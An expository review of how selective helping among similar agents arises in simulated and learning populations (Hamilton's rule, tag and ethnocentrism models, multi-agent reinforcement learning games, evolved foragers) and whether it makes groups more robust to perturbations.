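# Cooperation and Group-Level Robustness in Populations of Learning Agents

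## The claim, its terms, and what a fair test would compare

Evolutionary biology, game theory and computer science all study cooperation among agents, which may be animals, yeast cells, simulated robots or programs that play a game. Some of an agent's actions harm its own interests and also change how the others fare. Biologists have long asked how helping can persist when it harms the helper. People who train groups of programs face the same difficulty, because programs that each pursue their own reward tend to settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

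A group's robustness is how much of its performance it keeps when a perturbation occurs, meaning an unexpected change to its environment, resources or membership. One claim linking cooperation to robustness is that agents that protect or help others similar to themselves withstand perturbations better, as a group, than agents that act alone. The argument for this is that an agent with food to spare can carry a neighbour through a shortage, and if it helps only its own kind, less of its help goes to free riders, agents that take help and give none. However, similar agents may run into trouble at the same time, leaving none with anything to spare.

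The claim bundles three statements, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. Selective helping, which means helping only agents similar to oneself, can arise in a population and last.
2. Groups that have it do better than other groups in normal conditions.
3. Such groups lose less, or recover more, when a perturbation strikes.

### Learning agents and social dilemmas

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to reward or experience during its lifetime. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. It then adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In practice, the policy is often a neural network that turns an observation into a probability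 for each possible action.

Training usually aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number slightly below 1. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) sets γ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Help that benefits the agent only much later therefore adds little to the sum. The basic procedure also doesn't take other agents' rewards into account. An agent that trains on its own reward learns to help only if helping happens to raise that reward, or if the designer has included other agents' rewards in it.

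Many simulated agents do not learn. Each agent's behaviour is fixed from birth, and the population's behaviour changes only between generations, as agents with higher scores leave more copies. For these agents, "helping arose" means that helpers left more copies, whereas for learning agents it means that helping earned more reward. A result for one kind of agent may not hold for the other.

Both sorts of agent can face a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all lose if nobody cooperates. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Let two agents each decide whether to help the other, where helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 4. One agent's payoffs are then:

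| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 3 | −1 |
| Agent does not help | 4 | 0 |

The agent gains 1 by not helping, whatever the partner does. But if neither agent helps for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 3 they would each get if both helped.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to larger groups and to games that unfold over time. Under this definition, a player must score more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates while everyone else defects. Defecting must also score more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The payoffs in the table meet all of these conditions. Two games from the paper, Harvest and Cleanup, have become common test beds. In each,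 five players move about a grid for 1,000 steps, each player sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself, and an apple is worth 1 point.

In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, and they regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. A patch that the players strip bare stays bare until the game resets. Each player does best in the short run by picking fast, but if all five do so they soon empty the map, so cooperating means picking with restraint.

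In Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how clean a separate river is. As waste builds up in the river, growth slows in proportion, and beyond a certain level of waste no apples grow. The game starts just beyond that level, so somebody has to clean the river before anybody can eat. Cleaning earns no points and takes the cleaner away from the apples. Cooperating in this game means cleaning the river, and a player who waits in the field for others to do it is a free rider.

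Players in both games can also fine one another. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a fine takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. Hughes and colleagues tested whether the games are dilemmas by training some agents under rules that forced them to cooperate or to defect, then comparing the payoffs for each number of cooperators.

### Hamilton's rule

If not helping always pays 1 more, it is hard to see how helping could ever spread. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the best-known answer in 1964. A helping trait spreads when

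*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *r* their relatedness: the degree to which the two share inherited or assigned traits, beyond what chance would give. Take the payoffs from the table, with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. At relatedness 0.5 the left side is 2, which exceeds 1, and helping spreads. At relatedness 0.2 it is 0.8, and helping dies out. The tipping point is 0.25.

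The rule follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population helps. With probability *r* an agent's partner shares its trait, and otherwise the partner is drawn at random from the population. A helper therefore meets a helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Each meeting with a helper is worth *b*, and helping costs *c*, so a helper's average payoff exceeds a non-helper's by *rb* − *c*, whatever *p* is. With one agent in ten helping and relatedness 0.5, helpers average 1.2 and non-helpers 0.2. At relatedness 0.2, helpers average 0.12 and non-helpers 0.32. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma throughout, and only who meets whom has changed. Biologists call this process kin selection, in which the helping trait spreads because its benefits go to others who carry it.

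In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a white wall. A small neural network with 33 inherited connection weights steered each robot and determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. They set relatedness by filling groups with clones in different proportions, and set cost and benefit through the value of kept and shared items. They ran 25 combinations of relatedness and cost-to-benefit ratio, each in 20 populations, for 500 generations. Sharing became common wherever relatedness (*r*) exceeded the cost-to-benefit ratio (*c*/*b*) and nearly vanished wherever *r* was lower. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half and varied widely between populations, as expected when selection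 favors neither behavior.

That is strong support, but the design limits it. A shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on how many others help. The robots also did not learn during their lives. Finally, the experiment bears only on the first part of the claim, because nobody disturbed the groups.

### What "similar" can mean

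In the literature on helping, "similar" can mean that agents have the same tag, the same inherited traits or the same policy.

A tag is a visible label that other agents can use to decide whether to help the agent carrying it. Nothing guarantees that agents with a given tag behave in a particular way, so a free rider may carry the same tag as agents that help.

Hamilton's rule is about inherited traits, and agents need not recognise those traits for it to work. Faria and Gardner (2020), in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?*, list three routes by which help can reach relatives. The first is limited dispersal, in which offspring stay near their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives and even indiscriminate help reaches kin. The second is kin discrimination, in which individuals use some cue to tell relatives from strangers. The third is the "greenbeard" effect, in which a gene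 lets its bearer detect copies of that gene in others, whether or not they are family.

Agents with the same policy choose actions by the same rule, so they act alike in the same situation. This is rare among animals but easy to arrange among programs, since a designer can run one network in every member of a group. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports simulations in which robots always paired with a clone evolved a high rate of helping in all ten runs, while robots with random partners evolved almost none. A clone shares its partner's genome as well as its controller, so the result doesn't show which kind of similarity led to the helping. Programs can also be alike in one respect and different in another, in combinations that are rare among relatives. In one of the training schemes of Wang and colleagues, the players in a game had the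 same reward function but separate policies. This arrangement borrows from group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups with more of it outgrow or replace groups with less.

### Robustness, resilience and the level of output

Suppose a group produces 100 units a day. A storm cuts output to 60, and after some weeks it climbs back to 90. The group's robustness is the share of output it kept, which is 60 per cent. Its resilience is how far and how fast it recovered, which is 30 of the 40 lost units over some weeks. If a second group's output fell from 100 to 60 and stayed there, that group would be equally robust but not at all resilient.

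Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a city's power grid as an example. When an earthquake blacks out part of the city, robustness is the grid's ability to keep supplying power during the event, and resilience is its ability to return to normal service afterwards. In their experiments, they measured robustness by the reward a trained group earned during the perturbation. To measure resilience, they started the group in the disturbed state, removed the perturbation and let the group continue. Some groups recovered well from bad starting points but failed under constant noise, while others showed the opposite pattern.

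Usage varies, though. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (Shraga, Azran and colleagues, 2021) uses "group resilience" to mean the fraction of its original performance that a group maintains after a change, which is closer to robustness in the sense above.

The share of its output that a group keeps can also mislead. A group that falls from 40 to 38 keeps 95 per cent and looks far sturdier than the group that fell from 100 to 60, yet it made less before its fall than the other group made afterwards. Shraga and colleagues point out the extreme case: agents that do nothing can score as highly resilient because they have almost nothing to lose. The problem also appears in their own results for a game in which two or three taxis carry passengers around a grid. After the largest perturbations, agents that sent messages meant to influence one another kept 0.38 of a normal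 score of 149, and agents that broadcast their most surprising experiences kept 0.35 of a normal score of 221. The first group kept the larger share, but the second still scored higher, with roughly 77 points against 57. If only one of the two measures is reported, the choice of measure determines which group ranks higher.

### Why the parts of the claim come apart

Selective helping can become established without making groups more productive, as Faria and Gardner's model shows. The model divides a population into many groups. Each group's output is proportional to how much its members cooperate, but members who cooperate less than their companions take a larger share of it. A parameter β sets how steeply an agent's share falls as it cooperates more than the rest of its group. Selection leads to a cooperation level of *r* / (*r* + β(1 − *r*)), on a scale from 0 to 1.

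Suppose half the groups have relatedness 0.2, half have 0.8, and β is 0.5. Agents that cannot tell which kind of group they live in respond to the average relatedness, 0.5, and settle at a cooperation level of 0.67. Agents that can tell settle at 0.33 in the low-relatedness groups and 0.89 in the high-relatedness groups. Their average is 0.61, so discriminating between groups lowers overall cooperation. When β is 1, the two averages are equal. When β is 2, discriminating agents cooperate more, averaging 0.39 against 0.33. It is unclear which case is typical in nature. Faria and Gardner knew of no empirical study that had measured how kin discrimination changes the overall level of social behaviour.

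Simulation results support a similar point. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), parents evolved to feed their young, although each feeding only transferred energy between agents and added none to the total.

A group's performance in normal conditions is not enough to establish how well it copes with trouble. Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and electricity networks. Under mild perturbations, the groups that performed best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and the most resilient, but this link weakened as perturbations reduced performance more. The agents shared a single reward and did not help each other selectively, so the finding concerns cooperative groups in general. It still shows that the third part of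 the claim cannot be inferred from the second.

The reverse inference also fails. In the taxi game of Shraga and colleagues, agents that learned to signal so as to reduce their own surprise scored 140 in normal conditions, no better than the 141 scored by agents without communication. After the largest perturbations, the signalling agents kept 0.38 of their score, compared with 0.27 for the others. Results varied widely across the eight runs (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.17), so the gap is only suggestive. Even a proven advantage under stress would not show that selective helping can last. Two helpers in the prisoner's dilemma earn more than two non-helpers and could be far better placed to survive a bad season, but each would still gain by ceasing to help.

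### Three groups and a stated perturbation

A test of the whole claim has to compare selective helpers with isolated agents, which neither give nor receive help, because the claim compares them with "agents that act alone". But selective helpers might do better simply because they help, so testing whether similarity matters also requires indiscriminate helpers, which help others whether or not they are similar. In Faria and Gardner's model with β at 0.5, groups with no cooperation produce nothing, selective agents reach 0.61, and indiscriminate agents reach 0.67. Without the indiscriminate agents, the gain over no cooperation could be mistaken for a benefit of selectivity.

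Five selfish players in Harvest do not count as an isolated group, because each strips patches that the others depend on. If cooperators outlast them, it may be because cooperators avoid doing this damage to each other, and five players on separate plots might do just as well.

Where offspring stay near their parents, even indiscriminate help to neighbours goes to kin, so the experimenter has to mix the population, or at least measure who receives the help. The total amount of help should also match between the two helping groups, or a difference in quantity will be mistaken for an effect of selectivity. Indiscriminate helping may also die out before anyone can test it. In the model of *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, help that reduces the helper's own fitness never brings a net benefit when it is given to everyone, and help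 given by tag does better than this whenever the population has more than one tag. Researchers must let behaviour evolve or let agents learn it to find out whether selective helping can arise, but they may have to hold the behaviour of all three groups fixed to find out what it does for a group under stress.

A fair test needs to describe the perturbation as exactly as it describes the groups: what changes, by how much, for how long, and for whom. Li and colleagues tried 13 kinds, including noise in what agents observe, interference with their actions, and changes to the physical environment. Robustness to one kind did not predict robustness to another, and groups that withstood a small disturbance to every member could fail when a large one hit a single member. Who is hit matters a good deal when agents help selectively, because a shock to one agent leaves the rest of its circle able to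 help, while a shock to everyone with the same tag leaves the helpers as badly off as those who need help.

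## Agents that help those with the same label

In the simplest models of selective helping, similarity is just a number that each agent carries. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, built a widely cited model of this kind to find out whether helping can last among agents that rarely meet twice and remember nothing. Each agent has a tag *t* between 0 and 1 and a tolerance *T* of 0 or more. When agent A gets a chance to help agent B, it donates if

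|*t*(A) − *t*(B)| ≤ *T*(A),

so A helps whenever the gap between the two tags is no larger than A's tolerance. A donation costs A 0.1 and gives B 1. An agent with a tolerance of 0.5 helps most of the agents it meets, and an agent with a tolerance of 0 helps only those with exactly its own tag.

The population has 100 agents. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to donate, each time to a randomly drawn partner. Each agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. Mutation gives one offspring in ten a new random tag. It also shifts the tolerance of one in ten by a small random amount (a standard deviation of 0.01), with a minimum of 0. The same procedure can also represent learning in a fixed population, where agents copy the tag and tolerance of others that score better. Over 30 runs of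 30,000 generations each, agents donated in 73.6% of encounters.

The population goes through a cycle that this average doesn't show. At the start, tags and tolerances are spread evenly and agents donate about 67% of the time. Agents with low tolerance do well because they receive help from tolerant agents and donate little themselves. In the run the paper plots, average tolerance fell from about 0.5 to 0.020 by generation 70, and donations fell to 43%. But a few intolerant agents happened to have nearly the same tag, so they helped one another. Their offspring inherited the tag, and the cluster grew until it made up 75 to 80% of the population.

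Inside such a cluster, tolerance does little harm as long as nobody nearby exploits it. Since tolerance cannot fall below 0, random mutations raise it on average, from 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 at its end. Eventually a mutant appears with a tag close enough to attract the cluster's help and a tolerance too small to return it. The mutant receives help from most of the population, gives almost none, and leaves many offspring. Donations drop sharply while the old and new clusters coexist. They recover when the old cluster dies out, because the mutant's descendants share a tag and help each other. In the plotted run this happened at generations 226 and 356.

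These takeovers are the closest thing in the model to a perturbation, because the membership changes and the population's output falls and then recovers. But the invaded group never recovers. The donation rate rises again only because the invaders have replaced that group, so a population can be resilient while every tag group in it is fragile. The runs also lack a comparison with isolated agents, which would score 0 throughout and so have no output to lose.

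Cooperation in the model also falls sharply when agents have few chances to donate or when the cost of donating is high. With one or two chances per generation, agents donated in less than 5% of encounters. Three chances raised the rate to 74%, but ten raised it only to 79%. Raising the cost of a donation from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but the rate was 25% at a cost of 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

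### Agents that could not refuse their twins

Because tolerance cannot fall below 0 in this model, an agent always donates to a partner with an identical tag. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that this rule produced much of the cooperation. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) summarizes the dispute. Ten generations after a cluster becomes dominant, about 97% of its members have the same tag, so nearly all of them must help each other whether or not they benefit. Roberts and Sherratt reran the model, changing only the lower limit on tolerance to slightly below 0 so that an agent could refuse everyone. The donation rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

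The three modellers replied that this change had heavily biased mutation towards refusal. For an agent with a tolerance of 0.01, about one mutation in six is large enough to push its tolerance below 0, so refusers keep appearing in every cluster. When the modellers weakened this bias, or gave agents a separate yes-or-no trait for never donating, cooperation emerged again. The amount of cooperation depended on how often mutation produced refusers, the number of encounters, the cost of donating, and how agents reproduced. The modellers also denied having built cooperation into the model, pointing out that it collapsed in their own runs when encounters were few or the cost of donating was high.

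That last argument shows only that forced donation between twins isn't enough to produce cooperation, though such donation may still be necessary. Axelrod, writing with Ross Hammond (2005), later described the 2001 result as assuming a bias in favour of similar others, and reported that without such a bias, tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation.

In later models, tags can sustain cooperation under certain conditions even though agents can refuse to help their own kind. The main condition, according to McAvity and colleagues, is that tags mutate faster than strategies. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, describe the process behind this. Cooperators share a tag that defectors do not yet have. Defectors eventually acquire it and make it useless for cooperation, and some cooperators start again under a new tag. Cooperation persists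 if new tags appear quickly enough. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) also derives a condition for cooperation without spatial structure, though it notes that this had generally been difficult to achieve in earlier tag models.

### The ethnocentrism model

Hammond and Axelrod took a different route in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). They let agents refuse anyone, including agents with the same tag, and relied on geography to keep helpers together. Their world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, and each cell holds at most one agent. An agent has one of four tags and two inherited rules, one for neighbours with its own tag and one for neighbours with a different tag. Each rule is either to help or not to help, which gives four strategies:

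- ethnocentric: help only your own tag (selective helping)
- humanitarian: help everyone (indiscriminate helping)
- selfish: help no one
- traitorous: help only other tags.

Every run starts with an empty grid. In each cycle, one immigrant with random traits arrives in a random empty cell. Each agent then starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and meets each of its neighbours (at most four). Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. An agent that reproduces places a copy of itself in an adjacent empty cell, and each of the copy's traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

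An agent that neither gives nor receives help reproduces only slightly faster than it dies. If it exchanges help with four neighbours, its chance of reproducing rises to 20%. A selfish agent among four helpers has a 24% chance, but its offspring settle next to it and are selfish too, so it soon has fewer helpers. Local reproduction puts copies of the same strategy side by side, which favours helping much as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule.

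Over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles, 75% of agents were ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitorous. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tag model provides that selective helping can arise, because agents here could accept help from others with their tag without returning it, and these free riders were still outcompeted. But the tags may explain less of this result than they seem to. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) analyzed the model and concluded that the ability to tell tags apart can help maintain cooperation but does not create it.

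### Winning by exploiting indiscriminate helpers

There are two possible explanations for why selective helpers end up ahead. They might be better at shutting out free riders, since a selfish agent with a different tag gets nothing from them. Or they might gain directly at the expense of indiscriminate helpers, by accepting their help at the border between groups with different tags and giving none back.

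Runs with some of the strategies removed can distinguish between these explanations. If selective helpers win by shutting out free riders, indiscriminate helpers should do badly against selfish agents when no selective helpers are present. Each row of the table gives the average number of agents alive over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles, across ten worlds.

| Strategies allowed | Selective | Indiscriminate | Selfish | Traitorous | Total |
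|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 | 1,582 |
| All except selective | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 | 1,633 |
| Selective and selfish | 1,414 | – | 157 | – | 1,571 |
| Indiscriminate and selfish | – | 1,517 | 143 | – | 1,660 |
| Selective only | 1,615 | – | – | – | 1,615 |
| Indiscriminate only | – | 1,707 | – | – | 1,707 |
| Selfish only | – | – | 659 | – | 659 |

Indiscriminate helpers held off selfish agents at least as well as selective helpers did. They lost ground only when selective helpers were present, which suggests that selective helpers exploited them directly. At a border between the two, the selective helper gains 3 percentage points of reproductive chance from its neighbour, while the neighbour loses 1 by helping and receives no help in return.

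The timing is also consistent with this explanation. In 50 worlds with all four strategies, selective helpers took a lasting lead around cycle 300, when the grid filled up and clusters with different tags began to collide. Before that, indiscriminate helpers led in 16 worlds, selective helpers led in 16, and neither had a clear lead in 18. In a regression on the later cycles, the decline of indiscriminate helpers was directly associated with the growth of selective ones, and essentially none of the effect came through changes in the number of selfish agents.

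The single-strategy rows also provide a comparison with isolated agents, which most of this literature lacks, although the selfish agents still compete for space. In normal conditions, a world of only selfish agents supported 659 agents, compared with 1,615 for selective helpers and 1,707 for indiscriminate helpers. Indiscriminate helping supported the most because agents with different tags also helped each other. Selective helpers still win when the strategies compete, which leaves a somewhat smaller population than indiscriminate helpers would support.

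Bausch (2015) reported a compatible result in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*. When he removed groups from the model, higher levels of cooperation evolved. He also found that the original results were sensitive to the model's geographical assumptions. The benefit of tags may depend on how much an agent gives up to help. In the grid model of McAvity and colleagues, where agents react to a neighbour's tag without comparing it with their own, extra tags did little for cooperation when the helper gave up less than a quarter of what the recipient gained. When the helper gave up between a quarter and a half of that gain, populations with more tags kept more of their cooperation.

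### Changing the settings and disturbing a population

Hammond and Axelrod checked their result by doubling and halving the main parameters, including the size of the grid, the number of tags and the cost of helping. The final shares of the four strategies barely changed. People often call such a result robust, in the sense that it does not depend on a particular setting.

In other versions of the model, selective helpers can lose out. In *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags*, Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu (2021) let agents copy the strategies of more successful neighbours and replaced dead agents with immigrants. With the usual four strategies and fixed tags, cooperation abruptly gave way to pure defection once the cost of helping passed a critical value. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*,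 Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) scattered uninhabitable cells over the grid and used a snowdrift game, in which a player's best move is always the opposite of its partner's. When there were many tags, costs were low and the uninhabitable cells were not too tightly clustered, selective helpers became scarce and indiscriminate helpers took over.

Jeong and colleagues write of "fragility" and Zhang and colleagues of "anti-fragility", but both compare populations that lived under different conditions from the start. A population that develops under a high cost consists of lineages that did well under that cost, so these comparisons don't show how a population that developed under a low cost would respond if the cost suddenly doubled. It might shrink to a tenth of its size before recovering, or never recover, and neither outcome could be detected by comparing final shares between runs.

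One could test robustness in the ethnocentrism model by letting the grid fill, raising the death rate from 10% to 15% for a hundred cycles, and counting the survivors in worlds of selective, indiscriminate and selfish agents. Helpers might survive longer, because an agent that exchanges help with two neighbours has a 16% chance of reproducing, while a selfish agent on its own has a 12% chance, too low to replace its losses. But a helper with only one neighbour left has a 14% chance, which is also below the raised death rate, so the advantage could disappear as neighbours die. Only a simulation could show whether helpers would in fact survive longer.

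One experiment with the model did interfere with running populations, by making every immigrant for twenty cycles in a row an indiscriminate helper or, in other runs, a selective one. At the start of a run, this strongly affected which strategy led early on. From cycle 101 to cycle 120 it had a negligible effect, and selective helpers dominated by about cycle 300 in every condition. However, twenty arrivals are a mild disturbance, and the outcome of interest was which strategy led, not how many agents the population lost.

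### Faked tags and withheld help

The greenbeard effect works only while agents that carry the tag also help others who carry it. The mathematician Karl Sigmund describes the obvious way to cheat, which is to grow a green beard without being altruistic. If agents choose what to display, they can also copy a tag within their lifetime. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) points out that cooperators must then agree on a new tag to keep recognising each other.

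The damage from faked tags depends on how tightly the tag is linked to helping. Sigmund explains that if the link is neither too tight nor too loose, defectors can fake whichever tag becomes common, but cooperation survives by becoming linked to another tag. Some biological tags are much harder to fake. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather into a shared fruiting body, carriers of the gene *csA* direct benefits to one another. McAvity and colleagues note that the same protein, which makes cells adhere, produces both the recognition and the altruism. A cell can hardly display the protein without also adhering to others. Recognition can also be a matter of degree. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) cites work on amoebae in which cooperation depends on how compatible several recognition types are.

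An honest tag can still reduce the total amount of help. *Evil green beards* (2014) combines tags with assortment, the tendency of similar agents to meet each other. When assortment is low, indiscriminate helping cannot survive, but tags allow periods of cooperation that alternate with periods of defection. Indiscriminate helping could evolve without tags when assortment is high, but adding tags allows the evolution of agents that accept help from everyone and refuse to help bearers of other tags. These agents avoid the burden of helping outsiders and lose nothing as long as the outsiders keep helping them. In the resulting cycles, agents use tags to undermine cooperation that would otherwise include everyone.

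The ethnocentrism model has a lot of assortment because offspring settle beside their parents, and its selective helpers gain in just this way at the borders between clusters. Whether tag-based helping raises or lowers cooperation therefore depends on how much the population would have cooperated without tags.

### Similar policies instead of shared tags

An agent can change its behaviour without changing its tag. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a signal that avoids this weakness. Two players each submit a policy to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each policy observes one number measuring how differently the two policies make this very decision. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

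Suppose each policy consists of a threshold θ and cooperates if the observed difference is at most θ. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

If one player tries to cheat by lowering its threshold from 1 to 0.75, the gap becomes 0.25. The cheat then cooperates only if 0.25 plus noise is at most 0.75, which happens half the time. The other player keeps its threshold at 1 but sees the same gap, so it cooperates only three quarters of the time. In this game a player's expected payoff is 3 times the probability that its partner cooperates, plus the probability that it defects itself. The cheat's expected payoff is therefore 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.75, down from 3. In general, lowering the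 threshold by a small amount δ raises the cheat's probability of defecting by 2δ and its partner's by δ, so the cheat gains 2δ and loses 3δ. Neither player can raise its payoff by changing its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

The threshold plays the same role as tolerance in the model of Riolo and colleagues. In that model, agents compare tags and cannot observe each other's tolerance, so a mutant can lower its tolerance, keep its tag and still receive help. In the policy game, however, lowering the threshold by itself changes the signal.

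The paper shows that if the difference signal is the same whatever policies the players submit, the game has the same equilibria as it would without a signal. This applies to two agents with identical tags if nothing ties the tag to behaviour. The difference between their tags is 0 whether they help or not, so the only equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. This result is consistent with the tag models, where cooperation comes from an evolving population in which tags and helping are inherited together for a time.

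With a suitable signal, by contrast, any outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff that player could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. A signal with two values is enough, as long as it separates the intended policy from every other. Each policy then plays its part in the outcome when the signal indicates a match, and otherwise keeps its opponent's payoff as low as it can.

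This approach works only if the signal is credible. The paper suggests that a mediator might supply it, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. Noise can also limit cooperation. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is only 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, both thresholds must lie at or below the peak of the curve, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

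Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. When two randomly initialised policies took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Other policies were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to randomly generated opponents. When these policies then adapted to each other, they reached equilibria with partial cooperation.

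## Agents that help relatives: evolved foragers and reward-sharing learners

An agent can carry a tag without the behaviour that once went with it, but a parent and its child share much more than a tag. In the simulation by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, where parents evolved to feed their young, every newborn receives a copy of its parent's whole neural network, with a small random change to each weight. Whatever made the parent feed its young therefore passes to the child almost unchanged.

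### The energy budget of a forager

The agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 tiles where plants sprout at random. A run starts with 2,000 agents whose networks have random weights, and the grid holds at most 2,500. Each agent sees the 11-by-11 square of tiles around it and can tell which agents in that square are infants and which are its own offspring. At each step it moves forward, turns, eats, reproduces, feeds the agent directly in front of it, or idles.

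Energy determines which agents live and which reproduce:

- An agent starts life with 65 units, loses 0.1 at every step, and loses another 1 whenever it does anything but idle. It dies when its energy falls below 0.
- A plant gives 20 units, and an agent can store up to 200.
- An agent with at least 85 units can spend 30 to produce a child, which appears next to it.
- Feeding moves one plant's worth of energy from the feeder to the recipient.

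An agent is an infant for its first 100 steps and cannot reproduce during that time. An infant that acts at every step uses 110 units of energy before it grows up, so it needs three plants in addition to its starting energy. A parent that feeds it twice uses 42 units, including the energy for the two actions, and could have had another child for 30. Whether feeding helps the parent's line continue depends on how likely the child is to die without it.

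The simulation runs continuously, without scoring the agents, selecting the best to breed, or resetting the population. A lineage lasts if its members find enough food to reproduce. Each agent's network weights stay fixed for life, so the agents evolve but do not learn, and feeding can spread only if the children of feeders survive more often.

### Making infancy harder

A child's weights are nearly identical to its parent's, so relatedness is close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts that feeding will spread when the child gains more from a meal than the parent loses. The researchers couldn't set that gain and loss directly. Instead, they made life harder for infants without changing conditions for adults, so that a meal would be worth more to the child and the parent would lose no more by giving it up.

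They did this in three ways. In one set of runs, infants got only part of the energy in each plant they ate. In another, their attempts to eat sometimes failed, and in the third, their attempts to move sometimes failed. If a plant gives an infant 10 units of energy instead of 20, the constantly active infant needs five plants to reach adulthood instead of three.

To check that these settings made infancy more dangerous, the researchers first ran the simulation without the feeding action. A smaller share of infants generally survived in the harsher settings, though the trend was uneven and runs with the same setting varied a good deal. The researchers then restored the feeding action, ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each value of each setting, and took measurements over the last 50,000 steps.

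The amount of feeding is the number of successful feedings divided by the average population. Selectivity is harder to measure, because an infant that can barely move stays near its parent and may get fed because it is there. The researchers therefore recorded each time one agent faced another. Selectivity is the share of feedings that went to the feeder's own offspring minus the share of these encounters that involved the agent's own offspring. If 70% of feedings went to offspring and 50% of encounters involved offspring, selectivity would be 0.2. Agents that fed whoever was in front of them would score about 0.

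They estimated the benefit of feeding as the percentage by which infants that received food outlived infants that didn't. The amount and selectivity of feeding both rose roughly exponentially with this benefit. The table shows how much of the variation between runs each regression accounts for.

| Hardship varied | Amount against benefit | Selectivity against benefit | Amount against selectivity |
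|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | 31% | 14% | 81% |
| Success at eating | 14% | 4% | 85% |
| Success at moving | 30% | 25% | 86% |
| All runs together | 25% | 12% | 71% |

The last column is the best evidence for kin selection. In populations where agents fed others a lot, they also aimed the food at their own offspring, as one would expect if feeding spread because it reached kin.

The first two columns are weaker evidence than their statistically significant slopes suggest. An infant that lives to step 100 has ten times as long to receive food as one that dies at step 10, so fed infants would tend to outlive unfed ones even if the food did nothing for them. This gap in lifespan would be larger in populations that feed more, because the only infants that go unfed there are those that die very young. Some of the link between benefit and amount may therefore arise because more feeding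 raises the estimate of the benefit. Regressing on the hardship setting, which the researchers controlled, would avoid this problem.

### Birthplace and recognition

A parent could direct food to its child because it recognises the child or because the child is nearby. To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated all the simulations twice, removing one feature each time. In one set, agents could still see which others were infants but not which were their own. In the other, each newborn appeared at a random place on the grid instead of near its parent.

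Both changes weakened the relationship between the benefit of feeding and how much and how selectively agents fed others. Random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues conclude that limited dispersal did more than recognition to let feeding evolve.

That conclusion needs some care because the two removals are not equally thorough. A parent that cannot identify its child still sees an infant on the next tile shortly after giving birth, and that infant is very likely its own, so nearness and the infant marker together can substitute for recognition. With random birthplaces, the parent can still recognise its child but may never meet it. The result shows that recognition is of little use to a parent whose child is far away, but not that it would matter little if parents and children lived near each other among many other families.

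### A hardship that spared the helpers

Feeding evolved where infants struggled to survive alone, but the experiment does not show that feeding made those populations robust, because conditions were harsh from the first step of each run and never changed. The tag models that compared different losses to the helper also kept conditions fixed throughout each run.
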